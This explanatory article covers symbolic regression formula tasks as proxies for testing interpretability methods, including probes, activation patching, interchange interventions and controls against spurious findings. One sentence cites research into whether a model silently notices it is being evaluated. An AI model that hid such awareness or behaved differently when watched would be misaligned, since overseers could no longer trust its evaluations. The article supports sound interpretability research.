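# Symbolic regression tasks as a test of interpretability methods

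## What symbolic regression is and what interpretability methods claim to find

Symbolic regression is the search for a mathematical expression that fits a set of data points. Ordinary regression adjusts the coefficients of a fixed form, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also searches for the form itself. Interpretability is a separate field that studies what a trained neural network computes and how. A network can learn a short formula that a person can also write down in full, so researchers can train a network on data from a known formula, apply an interpretability method to the network, and compare the method's explanation with the formula. Such an exercise is a *formula task*, and the formula that generated the data is its *target formula*.

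### Fitting a formula to data

Suppose someone has recorded three inputs and one output, five times over:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The expression x1·x2 − 2·x3 fits all five rows, which no weighted sum of the three inputs plus a constant can do. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (Makke and Chawla, 2022), a survey of the field, uses it as its stock example. To find this expression, a program starts from a library of building blocks (addition, multiplication, perhaps sine or square root, some constants), combines them into candidate expressions, and searches for the one with the smallest error, usually the sum of the squared differences between predicted and recorded outputs.

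Most programs store a candidate as an expression tree. In the description that Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, give, each inner node holds an operation and each leaf holds a variable or a constant:

```
         −
       /   \
      ×     ×
     / \   / \
   x1  x2 2   x3
```

The program evaluates the tree from the leaves upward. On the last row of the data, the left branch gives 4 × 2 = 8, the right branch gives 2 × 1 = 2, and the top node gives 8 − 2 = 6. Reading the tree from top to bottom and left to right gives the sequence − × x1 x2 × 2 x3. This is Polish notation, which needs no brackets and lets a network built for text output a formula one symbol at a time.

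An expression can fit the available data and still be wrong. Three of the five rows have x2 = 2, and on those rows alone 2·x1 − 2·x3 fits just as well. A long enough expression can also fit almost any data set, including its noise. Many programs therefore penalise length. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as the squared error plus λ·C(f), where C(f) measures the complexity of the expression f, for instance by its number of operations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

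Symbolic regression is NP-hard, so no known method is sure to find the best expression in reasonable time as problems grow. The longest target in a well-known benchmark of physics equations is a tree with 40 nodes, and according to *NestyNet. III* there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label that tree without changing its shape. Many programs therefore use genetic programming, which *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes as recombining, perturbing and selecting from a population of random candidates over many generations. A short formula may exist even when such a search fails to find one.

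A successful search produces a formula that a person can reason with. Makke and Chawla give the example of predicting the force between two charged particles from their charges, q1 and q2, and their distance r. A linear model of the data is easy to read but almost certainly inaccurate. The ideal output of symbolic regression is Coulomb's law, k·q1·q2/r², from which anyone can see that doubling the distance divides the force by four. A neural network can also fit the data closely, but even a modest one, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, has 1,217 parameters, and reading them would not reveal the inverse-square relationship.

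That contrast can be overstated, since a formula can be too long for a reader to understand. Aldeia and de França complain that people in the field usually measure interpretability by the size of the expression, which they consider a vague notion.

### Networks and the methods that look inside them

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of neural network, is a stack of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values in the previous layer by its own weights, adds a number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs match the data. After training, they stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

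Current language models use a different design, the transformer. It works on a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or the symbols of a formula, and holds a vector of activations for each position. In each of its many layers, components called attention heads move information between positions, and small MLPs transform the vector at each position.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates behavioural interpretability, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines its activations and weights. Feature attribution is usually a behavioural method. It scores each input for its contribution to the output. For the Coulomb network, it would return one score each for q1, q2 and r. These scores indicate which inputs matter, but not how the network uses them.

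A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those activations, but the network may not use it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and observing the effect on the output. Ablation removes the component, for example by setting its activation to zero. Activation patching is less disruptive because it replaces the activation with the one the component had on another input, or with an average. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model that completes "the capital of France is". Patching in activations from the same sentence about Italy, one component at a time, shows which components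 move the answer from Paris towards Rome. It won't reveal components that carry information common to both sentences, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) define it as a part of the network's wiring that contains at least one path from the inputs to the outputs. They score a circuit by the share of inputs on which it alone gives a different answer from the full network. Faithfulness is the general term for agreement between an explanation and what the full model does.

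### Why wrong explanations are hard to catch

Nobody has an independent record of how an ordinary trained model arrives at its outputs, so a researcher who proposes a circuit or uses a probe to identify a concept has no known answer to check the result against. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and they list interpretations that convinced people but later turned out to be false.

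*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates how easily this happens. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity using the standard analysis. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an early transformer language model, with its weights set at random so that it had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple correlation analysis still found activations that tracked whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this with better than trivial accuracy. The paper acknowledges that this was an easy case, because a standard statistical correction would remove the spurious correlations. Worse cases are effects that look large compared with chance and shrink only when compared with the same analysis of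 a random network.

The difficulty is greatest where the tools would be most useful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to the documents that Anthropic publishes with its models, in which interpretability tools are used to investigate questions such as whether a model has noticed, without saying so, that it is being evaluated. No other method can confirm the answer, so the documents' conclusions are tentative. The paper proposes testing the tools on proxy questions, which resemble the real ones but have answers people can check. Failure on these questions is a bad sign for the harder cases, while success is informative only to the extent that the proxy resembles the real use.

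A formula task is a proxy of this sort, and a very simple one.

### Two levels of truth

The target formula y = sqrt((x1 − x2)² + (x3 − x4)²), for example, gives the distance between two points in a plane. Anyone can use it to compute the correct output for any input. The formula also makes it clear that all four inputs matter and that swapping x1 with x2 doesn't change the output. A researcher can therefore disprove any explanation in which x3 never makes a difference. This is *function-level truth*, the knowledge of which outputs belong to which inputs.

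*Mechanism-level truth* is knowledge of the steps by which a particular network produces its outputs, and the target formula alone does not provide it. A network might compute the output as the formula suggests, by first calculating an intermediate quantity I, the sum under the square root, and then taking the root. It might instead combine many overlapping approximations, with no neuron that tracks I, and its outputs could be equally accurate.

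In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained an MLP on this formula with a penalty that favours few, short connections. They found that the only active neuron in one layer had activations highly correlated with I. This is encouraging, but y rises whenever I rises, so a neuron that tracked y would also correlate with I. The correlation alone doesn't show which of the two the neuron tracks.

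The gap between the levels is easiest to see in a network small enough to search completely. Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A four-row table fully describes the network at the function level. The researchers enumerated the network's circuits and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways consistent with their activations, which makes about 45,500 readings across the 85 circuits.

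They also worked in the opposite direction, writing down two different algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

The network has one set of weights and carries out one calculation on each input, so there is a fact about what it does. But many simpler descriptions of that calculation pass the field's own tests, which suggests that the tests are too permissive, at least for networks with spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of readings fell as gates were added, up to about four. They also allow that an explanation may not need to be unique, and may be good enough if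 it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people to control it. On that view, having 45,500 readings is acceptable, but anyone who wants to know which steps the network takes has to choose among them, and the XOR table doesn't help with that.

Researchers can obtain mechanism-level truth by building a network instead of training it. Sharkey and colleagues describe networks with handcrafted weights, and programs that compile a known algorithm into a model's weights. The researcher then knows the steps the network follows, but the network may not resemble a trained one.

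### Four roles for a formula

This research uses formulas and symbolic regression in four roles, each with its own standard for a right answer. The roles are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary.

Researchers can train a network to compute a formula, as Liu and colleagues did with their distance formula, and then study the network. The formula gives the correct outputs, which the network matches only as closely as its training allowed. Researchers still have to find the mechanism the network uses to produce its own outputs.

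A formula can also be the function that a tool must describe. No network is needed, because the tool can submit inputs to the formula, receive outputs, and describe the function from those. Function-level truth is then exact, since the tool queries the formula itself rather than an imperfect model of it. The benchmark of Aldeia and de França is close to this arrangement. They generated data from 100 physics equations and checked feature-importance methods against the equations, but most of the explanations are of regression models fitted to the data. They point out that a poor explanation may therefore result from the model rather than the explainer.

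Symbolic regression can itself be an interpretability tool. In symbolic distillation, the researcher records the inputs and outputs of a trained network, or of one part of it, and searches for an expression that fits them. Makke and Chawla mention this use as a way to turn a "blackbox" model into a "whitebox" one. The expression should describe what the network computes, including its mistakes. If the network learned Coulomb's law badly, a tool that returns the exact law has misdescribed the network.

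Lastly, researchers can study a transformer that itself performs symbolic regression. After training on many data sets paired with their formulas, such a model takes in a set of data points and writes an expression symbol by symbol. Given the five rows above, it might produce − × x1 x2 × 2 x3. The formula is now the model's output, so a correct formula shows that the transformer did the task, but not which attention heads and layers led it to write a multiplication sign in second place. As with a language model that writes English, researchers do not know this in advance.

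## Choosing formulas, input ranges and networks for a test

Before researchers can study a network trained on a formula, they have to choose the formula, the range of each input, the amount of noise, the size of the network and the number of training runs. Each choice limits what an interpretability method can find, so a poor choice can make a method look better or worse than it is.

### Picking a formula for its structure

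It helps to start from the property that the method should reveal. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, list properties that make physics equations easier to discover than arbitrary functions. They include symmetry, separability (the formula splits into parts with no variables in common, which are then added or multiplied) and compositionality (the formula is a chain of simple operations, each on one or two values). The equations they collected supply short examples of these and of two further structures:

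| Structure | Formula | What a correct explanation should reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant inputs | F = μN, with contact area and speed added to the data | Contact area and speed never change F |
| Independent parts | K = ½m(u² + v² + w²) | For a given m, the effect of u doesn't depend on v or w |
| Shared terms | θ = 1 + nα/(1 − nα/3) | n and α matter only through their product |
| Nested steps | m = m0/√(1 − v²/c²) | A ratio, then a square, a subtraction, a root and a division |
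| Symmetry | P = κ(T2 − T1)A/d | Raising both temperatures equally leaves P unchanged |

Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) give the friction example, with its two useless columns, in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*. They point out that someone who did not yet know the law might well have measured contact area and speed too.

The target formula determines irrelevance, independence and symmetry because they are properties of its outputs, but nesting and sharing depend partly on how the formula is written. For example, 1 + nα/(1 − nα/3) can be rewritten as 9/(3 − nα) − 2, where nα occurs only once. A researcher who expects to find a reused nα inside the network is therefore testing a guess about the steps the network takes. A somewhat better test of sharing uses a network with two outputs that depend on the same quantity, such as sin(x1·x2)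 and (x1·x2)², although the network may still compute the product twice.

A series of formulas that differ by one ingredient is also useful. De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues built one for symbolic regression programs in *SRBench++*. Their easiest formula is 0.4·x1·x2 − 1.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 + 1. The next adds a logarithm of a third input, another divides the first formula by 0.2(x1² + x2²) + 1, and the hardest also adds a sine to the numerator. If a method handles the division but fails once the sine is added, the researcher can start by examining how it treats the sine.

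Another of their tasks provides five clean inputs along with noisy copies of the terms that make up the answer, such as 0.77·x1·x2. A program can get a decent fit by adding up the copies, but it needs the clean inputs to get the best fit. If a network replaces the program, the formula no longer shows which inputs the network used, so this task suits a method whose findings the researcher can check by intervening on the network.

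### Input ranges

Suppose the target is y = sin(x) and the researcher draws x from 0 to 0.3. Since sin(0.3) is 0.2955, sin(x) and x differ by less than 0.005 everywhere in the range. The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average output. A perfect model scores 1. On these inputs the straight line y = x scores about 0.9996, which is above the 0.999 that Matsubara and colleagues require to count a model as accurate.

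A network trained on such data may have learned a straight line. An interpretability method that reports a straight line would then describe the network correctly but be scored as wrong, because the line doesn't match the formula in the answer key. Drawing x from 0 to 3 avoids this problem, because sin(x) rises to 1 and then falls to 0.14 over that range, so a straight line fits it poorly.

The input range also affects probe results. Udrescu and Tegmark drew most of their inputs uniformly between 1 and 5. In that range, x and x² have a correlation of 0.99, so a probe that seems to find x² in a network's activations may only have found x. If x runs from −5 to 5 instead, the correlation is zero. Using only positive inputs also makes it impossible to tell x from its absolute value.

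Matsubara and colleagues similarly argue that, with narrow input ranges, data from relativity cannot be told apart from data that follow classical physics. For example, the relativistic sum of two speeds is (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). When both speeds are a tenth of the speed of light, the denominator is 1.01, and at a hundredth it is 1.0001, so a model that ignores the denominator would fit almost as well.

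Wide ranges bring a different difficulty. If three inputs each span a factor of 100, their product spans a factor of a million, and a network trained to reduce squared error will mostly attend to the largest outputs. Researchers often respond by standardising the inputs, which means subtracting each input's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This changes the formula. Write x1 as m1 + s1·z1 and x2 as m2 + s2·z2, where z1 and z2 are the standardised inputs. The product x1·x2 then becomes

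s1·s2·z1·z2 + s1·m2·z1 + s2·m1·z2 + m1·m2,

which has a separate term for each input. A method that reports such separate effects is right about the function the network received, so the answer key has to use the same scale as the network.

Inputs outside the training range need their own test. De Franca and colleagues generate training data from −15 to 15 and test data from 15 to 40, because many models that agree within a limited range diverge beyond it. A network could fit the formula almost perfectly inside the training range and still fail outside it, and an explanation of the network should reproduce that failure.

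### Noise, network size and seeds

Noise in the training outputs makes weak terms harder to detect, and a large network can memorise it. If the test outputs are noisy too, the best possible score falls. De Franca and colleagues scale their noise to make up a chosen share of the total variation in the output. At a share of 0.1, even the true formula would reach an R² of only about 0.9 on noisy test data. They avoid this in their noise task by testing on clean outputs, which anyone can generate from a known formula.

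Even modest noise can change which method performs best. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) presents an updated program and reports that it is typically orders of magnitude more robust to noise than earlier methods. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this program against 13 others on physics equations. Without noise, it found the exact formula 53% of the time, nearly twice as often as the runner-up, but four other programs did better at noise levels above 0.01. It is sensible to begin an interpretability test without noise and add it only once the method works, because otherwise a failure could come from the data, the network or the method.

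Network size involves a similar trade-off. Udrescu and Tegmark used six hidden layers, three of 128 neurons and three of 64, or about 50,000 parameters for a formula with four inputs. They trained each network on 80,000 data points. They needed the network only as an accurate stand-in for the unknown function, to estimate outputs at points where their program had no data. So much spare capacity is a drawback for anyone who wants to interpret the network, because Méloux and colleagues found that the number of valid interpretations of a tiny XOR network rose sharply as its layers grew. But a network that is too small may not fit the formula. It is probably safest to test a method on the smallest network that fits well, and then on a larger one to see whether the method still works.

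Test designers also have to choose the number of random seeds. A seed fixes a program's random choices, which for a network include its starting weights and often the split between training and test data. La Cava and colleagues ran each program ten times per data set with different seeds, and *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) raised this to 30. Repeated runs let them measure how much a program's score depends on chance. Another reason to repeat runs with networks is that each seed produces a different set of weights and perhaps a different mechanism, so results from one seed describe only one network.

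Ten successes in ten runs don't rule out a high failure rate, since a method that fails on a quarter of networks has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding on all ten. Thirty successes out of thirty would make a failure rate much above one in ten unlikely. How the runs are combined also matters. In one of their main comparisons, Aldeia and colleagues score each program by the best of its 30 runs on a data set, which they call an optimistic view. This suits a user who can run a program 30 times and keep the best formula, but someone testing an interpretability method needs to know how it does on a typical network.

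### Ready-made collections

Udrescu and Tegmark assembled the Feynman equations to test their program. The set has 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and 20 harder ones from other textbooks, with one to nine inputs each. Every equation comes with 100,000 rows of generated data and a table of physical units. Their program found all 100 main equations, while the best earlier publicly available software found 71. On the harder set, their program raised the success rate from 15% to 90%.

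SRBench is a wider comparison of symbolic regression programs. The 2021 edition, which La Cava and colleagues describe, has 252 data sets. The formula is known for 130 of them, which are the Feynman equations and a group of problems from dynamical systems, where the task is to find a differential equation. The other 122 are "black-box" problems, which Cava Lab's *Datasets* page on the project's website defines as problems whose true model is unknown or not sought. Of these, 76 are also synthetic.

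The 2025 edition has fewer data sets but runs each program more often. Aldeia and colleagues compared 25 programs, up from 14, on 24 data sets. Twelve are black-box problems from the earlier edition. To choose them, the team dropped data sets that were too easy, grouped the rest by size and by how the earlier programs had performed, and took one from each group. They also capped the share of Friedman data sets, a family of synthetic problems, at a quarter. These had made up half of the black-box problems in 2021 and had biased the results.

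The other twelve come from science, and include Edwin Hubble's 1929 measurements of galaxies and data generated from known laws with 1% to 20% noise. They have between 6 and 236 rows each, and two of them have no accepted true equation. This is closer to real scientific work, but it is a poor source of formula tasks for networks, which need far more data. Anyone after clean data in quantity will do better with the 2021 edition. (The years are the safest labels: Cava Lab's *SRBench*, the project's main page, calls the 2021 edition version 2.0, while Aldeia and colleagues call it 1.0.)

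Matsubara and colleagues built the SRSD collection to address problems they saw in the Feynman data. The original data treat the speed of light as a variable and sample it between 1 and 5. Quantities that should be whole numbers take fractional values. About a quarter of the problems have duplicates. For example, the friction law F = μN and the electric force law F = qE become the same problem when every input is sampled between 1 and 5. None of the original data sets contains an irrelevant input.

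SRSD keeps the 120 equations but fixes the physical constants and gives most variables ranges that suit a typical experiment, usually on a logarithmic scale. A second set of 120 adds one to three random dummy variables to each problem. None of the eight programs tested reliably ignored the dummies. PySR, an evolutionary program, recovered 60% of the easy formulas without dummies and 20% with them. DSR, which trains a network to propose formulas, kept its accuracy, but about 45% of its accurate equations contained at least one dummy. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model uses the right inputs, and there's no obvious reason neural networks would be different.

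All of these collections are used to rank programs that take in data and return a formula. To test an interpretability method with them, a researcher has to train a network on each formula, decide which structure the formula is there to test, and record that structure in an answer key. The researcher should also remove duplicates and any formula whose input range hides the structure. The SRSD dummy variables need rescaling before a network can use them, since their sizes run from about 10⁻³³ to 10³³. Scoring also has to be based on a match with the network instead of the target formula.

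The word "interpretability" in the SRBench literature can mislead here, because a high ranking for short formulas doesn't show whether anyone can explain a trained network. De Franca and colleagues object that SRBench judges interpretability by the size of the expression on real-world data and by an exact match with the true formula on synthetic data. They argue that experts weigh much more than size, and for their own benchmark they asked an expert to judge competing models of COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state. La Cava and colleagues had already conceded much of the point, calling size a proxy and noting that a simple model may still be uninterpretable or wrong. The way size is measured has also changed. The 2021 edition counted symbols both before and after automatic simplification, while the 2025 edition applies only trivial simplification because the software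 is unreliable and can make an expression longer.

### Checks before applying a method

The most important check is that the network fits held-out data, which it did not see in training. If it doesn't, the target formula is the wrong standard for judging an interpretation of the network. Udrescu and Tegmark set a tolerance of 0.01 on the held-out error before their program would rely on a network, and in practice they got errors between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the typical output. How small the error must be depends on the structure under test. If a network's typical error is 0.01, we can't tell whether it learned sin(x) or x on inputs from 0 to 0.3, because the two differ by less than 0.005 over that range.

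Fitting a straight line to the same data is a quick second check. Aldeia and colleagues dropped black-box data sets on which linear regression reached an R² above 0.99, and the same rule would have excluded the sine example.

The researcher can then test whether the network's outputs have the structure that the formula has. For an irrelevant input, this means varying it while holding the others fixed. For symmetry, Udrescu and Tegmark add the same amount to two inputs and accept the symmetry if the output moves by less than seven times the network's held-out error. Their test for independent factors relies on a small identity. If f(x1, x2) is a product g(x1)·h(x2), then for any constants c1 and c2 where f isn't zero,

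f(x1, x2) = f(x1, c2) · f(c1, x2) / f(c1, c2).

With c1 = c2 = 3 at the point (2, 5), the right-hand side for x1·x2 is 6 × 15 / 9 = 10, which is correct. For x1 + x2 it is 5 × 8 / 6, or about 6.7, but the true value is 7. A split passes if the average discrepancy is below ten times the held-out error.

These checks use only outputs, so they can't determine the network's internal steps, but they can correct the answer key. If the output of a network trained on the friction law shifts when only the contact area changes, that network uses the contact area, and a method that reports this is right. The checks have to be run on the network from every seed, because one network may ignore the irrelevant input while another trained on the same data uses it.

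## Checking whether a network uses the quantities in its formula

A network can fit x1·x2 without ever multiplying x1 by x2. It might compute

((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²) / 4,

which equals x1·x2 for all inputs. For 0.6 and 0.2 the squares are 0.64 and 0.16, and a quarter of their difference is 0.12, the same as 0.6 × 0.2. This route is not far-fetched. A neuron applies its nonlinear function to a weighted sum, so it can't multiply two inputs directly. If that function happened to be squaring, two neurons could produce the product exactly, one taking x1 + x2 and the other x1 − x2. Networks with more usual functions have to approximate the product somehow, and knowing the formula doesn't tell a researcher how.

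The routes do differ in their intermediate quantities, which gives researchers something to look for:

1. List the intermediate quantities in each plausible way of computing the formula.
2. Train a probe for each quantity at each layer, to find places where the network may hold it.
3. At each of those places, replace the activations with those from another input.
4. Compare the new output with the one the formula predicts if only that quantity had changed.

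### A worked check

One example formula is y = sqrt(A + B), where A = (x1 − x2)² and B = (x3 − x4)². The *base* is the input the network is processing, and the *source* is the input that supplies the replacement activations.

| | x1, x2, x3, x4 | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Source | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.0 |

Suppose a probe suggests that a group of neurons holds A. The researcher runs the network on the source, records the activations of that group, and copies them into a run on the base. If the group holds A and nothing else that later layers use, the output should become sqrt(0.36 + 0.16) = sqrt(0.52), or about 0.72. Other results point to other explanations:

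| Output after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | The network doesn't use this group, or another part makes up for the change |
| 0.62 | The group supplies half of the network's value for A |
| 1.00 | The group holds A + B, or y itself |
| 0.85 | The group holds B |
| 0.81 | The group holds x1 but not x2 |
| 0.45 | The group holds x2 but not x1 |

A single pair of inputs can give the right number by accident, so the test needs many pairs. It also helps to compare the result with the network's output on (0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0), an ordinary input that has the source's A and the base's B. If the network returns a slightly wrong value there, such as 0.74, a clean swap should also give 0.74.

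Even a perfect score does not show that the group holds only A. A group that holds x1 − x2, or x1 and x2 unchanged, would also give 0.72, because later layers can compute A from those values. Swapping the first two inputs themselves gives 0.72 in any accurate network. To narrow down what the group holds, the researcher can compare its activations on inputs with the same A. If they differ between (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), the group holds more than A, perhaps the sign of x1 − x2. If they also differ between (0.9, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1), it holds more than x1 − x2.

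The same test can distinguish the two ways of computing a product. With base input (0.6, 0.2) and source input (0.9, 0.1), replacing only the base's (x1 + x2)² with the source's changes it from 0.64 to 1. The base's (x1 − x2)² stays at 0.16, so the output should become (1 − 0.16)/4 = 0.21. If the group holds the product instead, the output should be 0.09, the product of the source inputs.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

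Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call this kind of swap an *interchange intervention*. It is activation patching with a prediction attached. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm returns 6. If someone sets S to the value it has on (4, 5, 6), which is 9, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. The network passes if copying the activations at some location L from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) also produces 12, and if the match holds for every other pair:

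C[S ← a′](a) = N[L ← a′](a) for all inputs a and a′.

Here C is the algorithm, N is the network, a is the base and a′ is the source. The arrow means "takes the value it has on".

The algorithm in this test is a *causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. These rules determine what happens after an intervention, which fixes a variable by hand. A network is also a causal model, with a variable for every neuron. A simpler causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a more detailed one if it responds to interventions in the same way. Geiger and colleagues use a version called constructive abstraction, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no overlap, and requires that setting a variable has the same effect as the corresponding change to its group.

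Testing a network with interchange interventions is stricter than measuring its accuracy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that is always right on ordinary inputs but gives wrong answers under these interventions. The proposed algorithm therefore fails for that choice of neurons, though it may still pass for another.

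Few trained networks match an algorithm on every pair. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, therefore measures approximate matches by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. For a formula with continuous outputs, the experimenter has to choose how close two answers must be to count as the same, and a small multiple of the network's held-out error seems a reasonable tolerance. The choice of pairs also matters, because if A is nearly equal in the base and the source, the swap should change almost nothing, and a group of neurons that the network ignores will pass the test. To avoid this, Geiger and colleagues look for "impactful" pairs, for which the swap changes the algorithm's answer.

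A network may also spread a quantity over many neurons rather than hold it in a separate group. *Distributed alignment search* looks for such quantities by learning a rotation of a layer's activations. The rotation gives the layer new axes, each a weighted mixture of neurons, and the swap exchanges values along one or a few of these axes. The function that translates activations into the new coordinates is called an *alignment map*. The search adjusts this map to make the network give the algorithm's answers after a swap as often as possible, so a high score is partly a result of the search.

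### Probes that read unused information

Geiger and colleagues use a small network to show why a probe can't replace these interventions. The network adds three inputs, i, j and k. Its three hidden neurons hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first neuron recovers i + j perfectly, but swapping that neuron's activation doesn't change the output.

They found the same gap in BERT, which they had trained to classify the logical relation between two sentences. They generated the sentences from templates and computed the correct answers with a known algorithm. Probes could read one of the algorithm's intermediate results at nearly every location the researchers considered, but interchange interventions found only a few where that result affected BERT's answer.

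A flexible probe given x1 and x2 can also learn to subtract them and square the result, and it will then recover A from a layer where the network has computed nothing. A linear probe is safer. If the researcher draws the inputs evenly and independently between 0 and 1, A has zero correlation with each of them, so a linear probe on the raw inputs cannot predict A at all. It may still succeed on a layer of untrained neurons, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a random weighted sum of the inputs, and a weighted sum of a hundred such outputs can approximate a smooth quantity like A. The right baseline is therefore the same probe's score on the same layer before training.

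Another control is to train the probe on random but consistently assigned labels. Geiger and colleagues subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one. The difference, called the probe's *selectivity*, corrects for the probe's ability to memorise, but not for information that the network contains and doesn't use. In their BERT experiment, this correction did not change the overall pattern of results.

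### Swaps that give the wrong answer

Interventions can also fail, and the most familiar failure is a swap that changes nothing even though the network uses the swapped neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes such failures to redundant pathways, each able to produce the behaviour alone. When one is removed, another compensates, which some researchers call the hydra effect. In the distance example, the output would stay at 0.50 or move only partway, to a value such as 0.62. Swapping several groups of neurons at once can expose the backup pathway, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

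In the opposite failure, a swap produces the right answer through neurons that play no part in the network's ordinary computation. For example, a layer might have three neurons. The first holds A, but no later neuron uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input. The third holds A + B. The network adds twice the second neuron's value to the third's and outputs the square root of the sum, which is correct as long as the second neuron stays at 0.

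Suppose an alignment search selects the sum of the first two neurons as where the network stores A. This sum is 0.09 on the base and 0.36 on the source. The swap sets the sum to 0.36 and leaves the difference between the two neurons at 0.09, so the first becomes 0.225 and the second becomes 0.135. The output is then sqrt(0.25 + 2 × 0.135) = sqrt(0.52), or 0.72. The match is perfect on this pair and every other, but it depends on the second neuron, which is active only when someone intervenes. Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2023. The researcher can catch this one by checking whether the swap pushes any activation to a value it never takes on ordinary inputs.

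That check isn't enough if the alignment map can do more than rotate. With the second neuron removed, the layer can be described by two new numbers: the first neuron, which is A, and the third minus the first, which is B. Changing the first number to 0.36 and keeping the second at 0.16 sets the third neuron to 0.52, and the output is again 0.72. The activations after this swap match those on the ordinary input (0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0). Yet the network never reads the first neuron and has already added A to B before this layer, so A looks like a separate quantity only because the alignment map does the subtraction.

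In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) study mistakes of this kind. A parasite feature joins two directions in the activations that the network itself doesn't connect. One direction separates inputs by some quantity, and the other changes the output. For a quantity with two values, they prove that a linear map can always join the two directions if the first separates the inputs cleanly enough and the second controls the output reliably. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

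Their most relevant experiment uses two-digit addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The candidate quantity is the carry, which is 1 when the units add up to more than 9. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. Swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should give 81. The researchers did not find the carry using rotations. When they used a slightly more general map, with a free linear step in two dimensions, the swaps worked well in several layers. They then deleted those two dimensions from the layer where the swaps had worked best, and the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting two random dimensions instead gave an average of 99.12%. The model therefore hardly depends on the supposed carry, although the researchers acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the deletion.

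With nonlinear maps, the test can become uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the possible inputs can be listed one by one and that no layer loses information about the input. A powerful enough map can then decode the input from any layer, compute what the algorithm would output, and return activations that produce that output.

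A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that a search will find it, so the paper also reports experiments. One task was to decide, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On a small MLP with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy. Another task involved working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and on untrained language models the accuracy was 100%. These networks could not do the tasks at all. Linear maps did much better on trained language models than on untrained ones, which is a reason to prefer them, but a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss any quantity that the network holds in a nonlinear form. The paper offers no principled way to weigh that risk against the risk that complex maps will score well on a network that can't do the task.

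### Controls for a formula task

Since alignment search can succeed on a network that has learned nothing, the basic control is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a hypothesis test. If training makes no difference, the trained network has a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of scoring higher than all of 20 randomised ones. The paper also suggests shuffled labels and partly trained networks, which are useful here because if the search finds A before the network can compute distances, it has found something else. Small MLPs train quickly, so these controls take little time.

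Untrained networks don't test whether the search can tell one mechanism from another. For that, the researcher can repeat it with a wrong formula of about the same complexity. The most demanding choice has the correct outputs but different intermediate steps. For a product, one candidate is

((x1 + x2)² − x1² − x2²) / 2.

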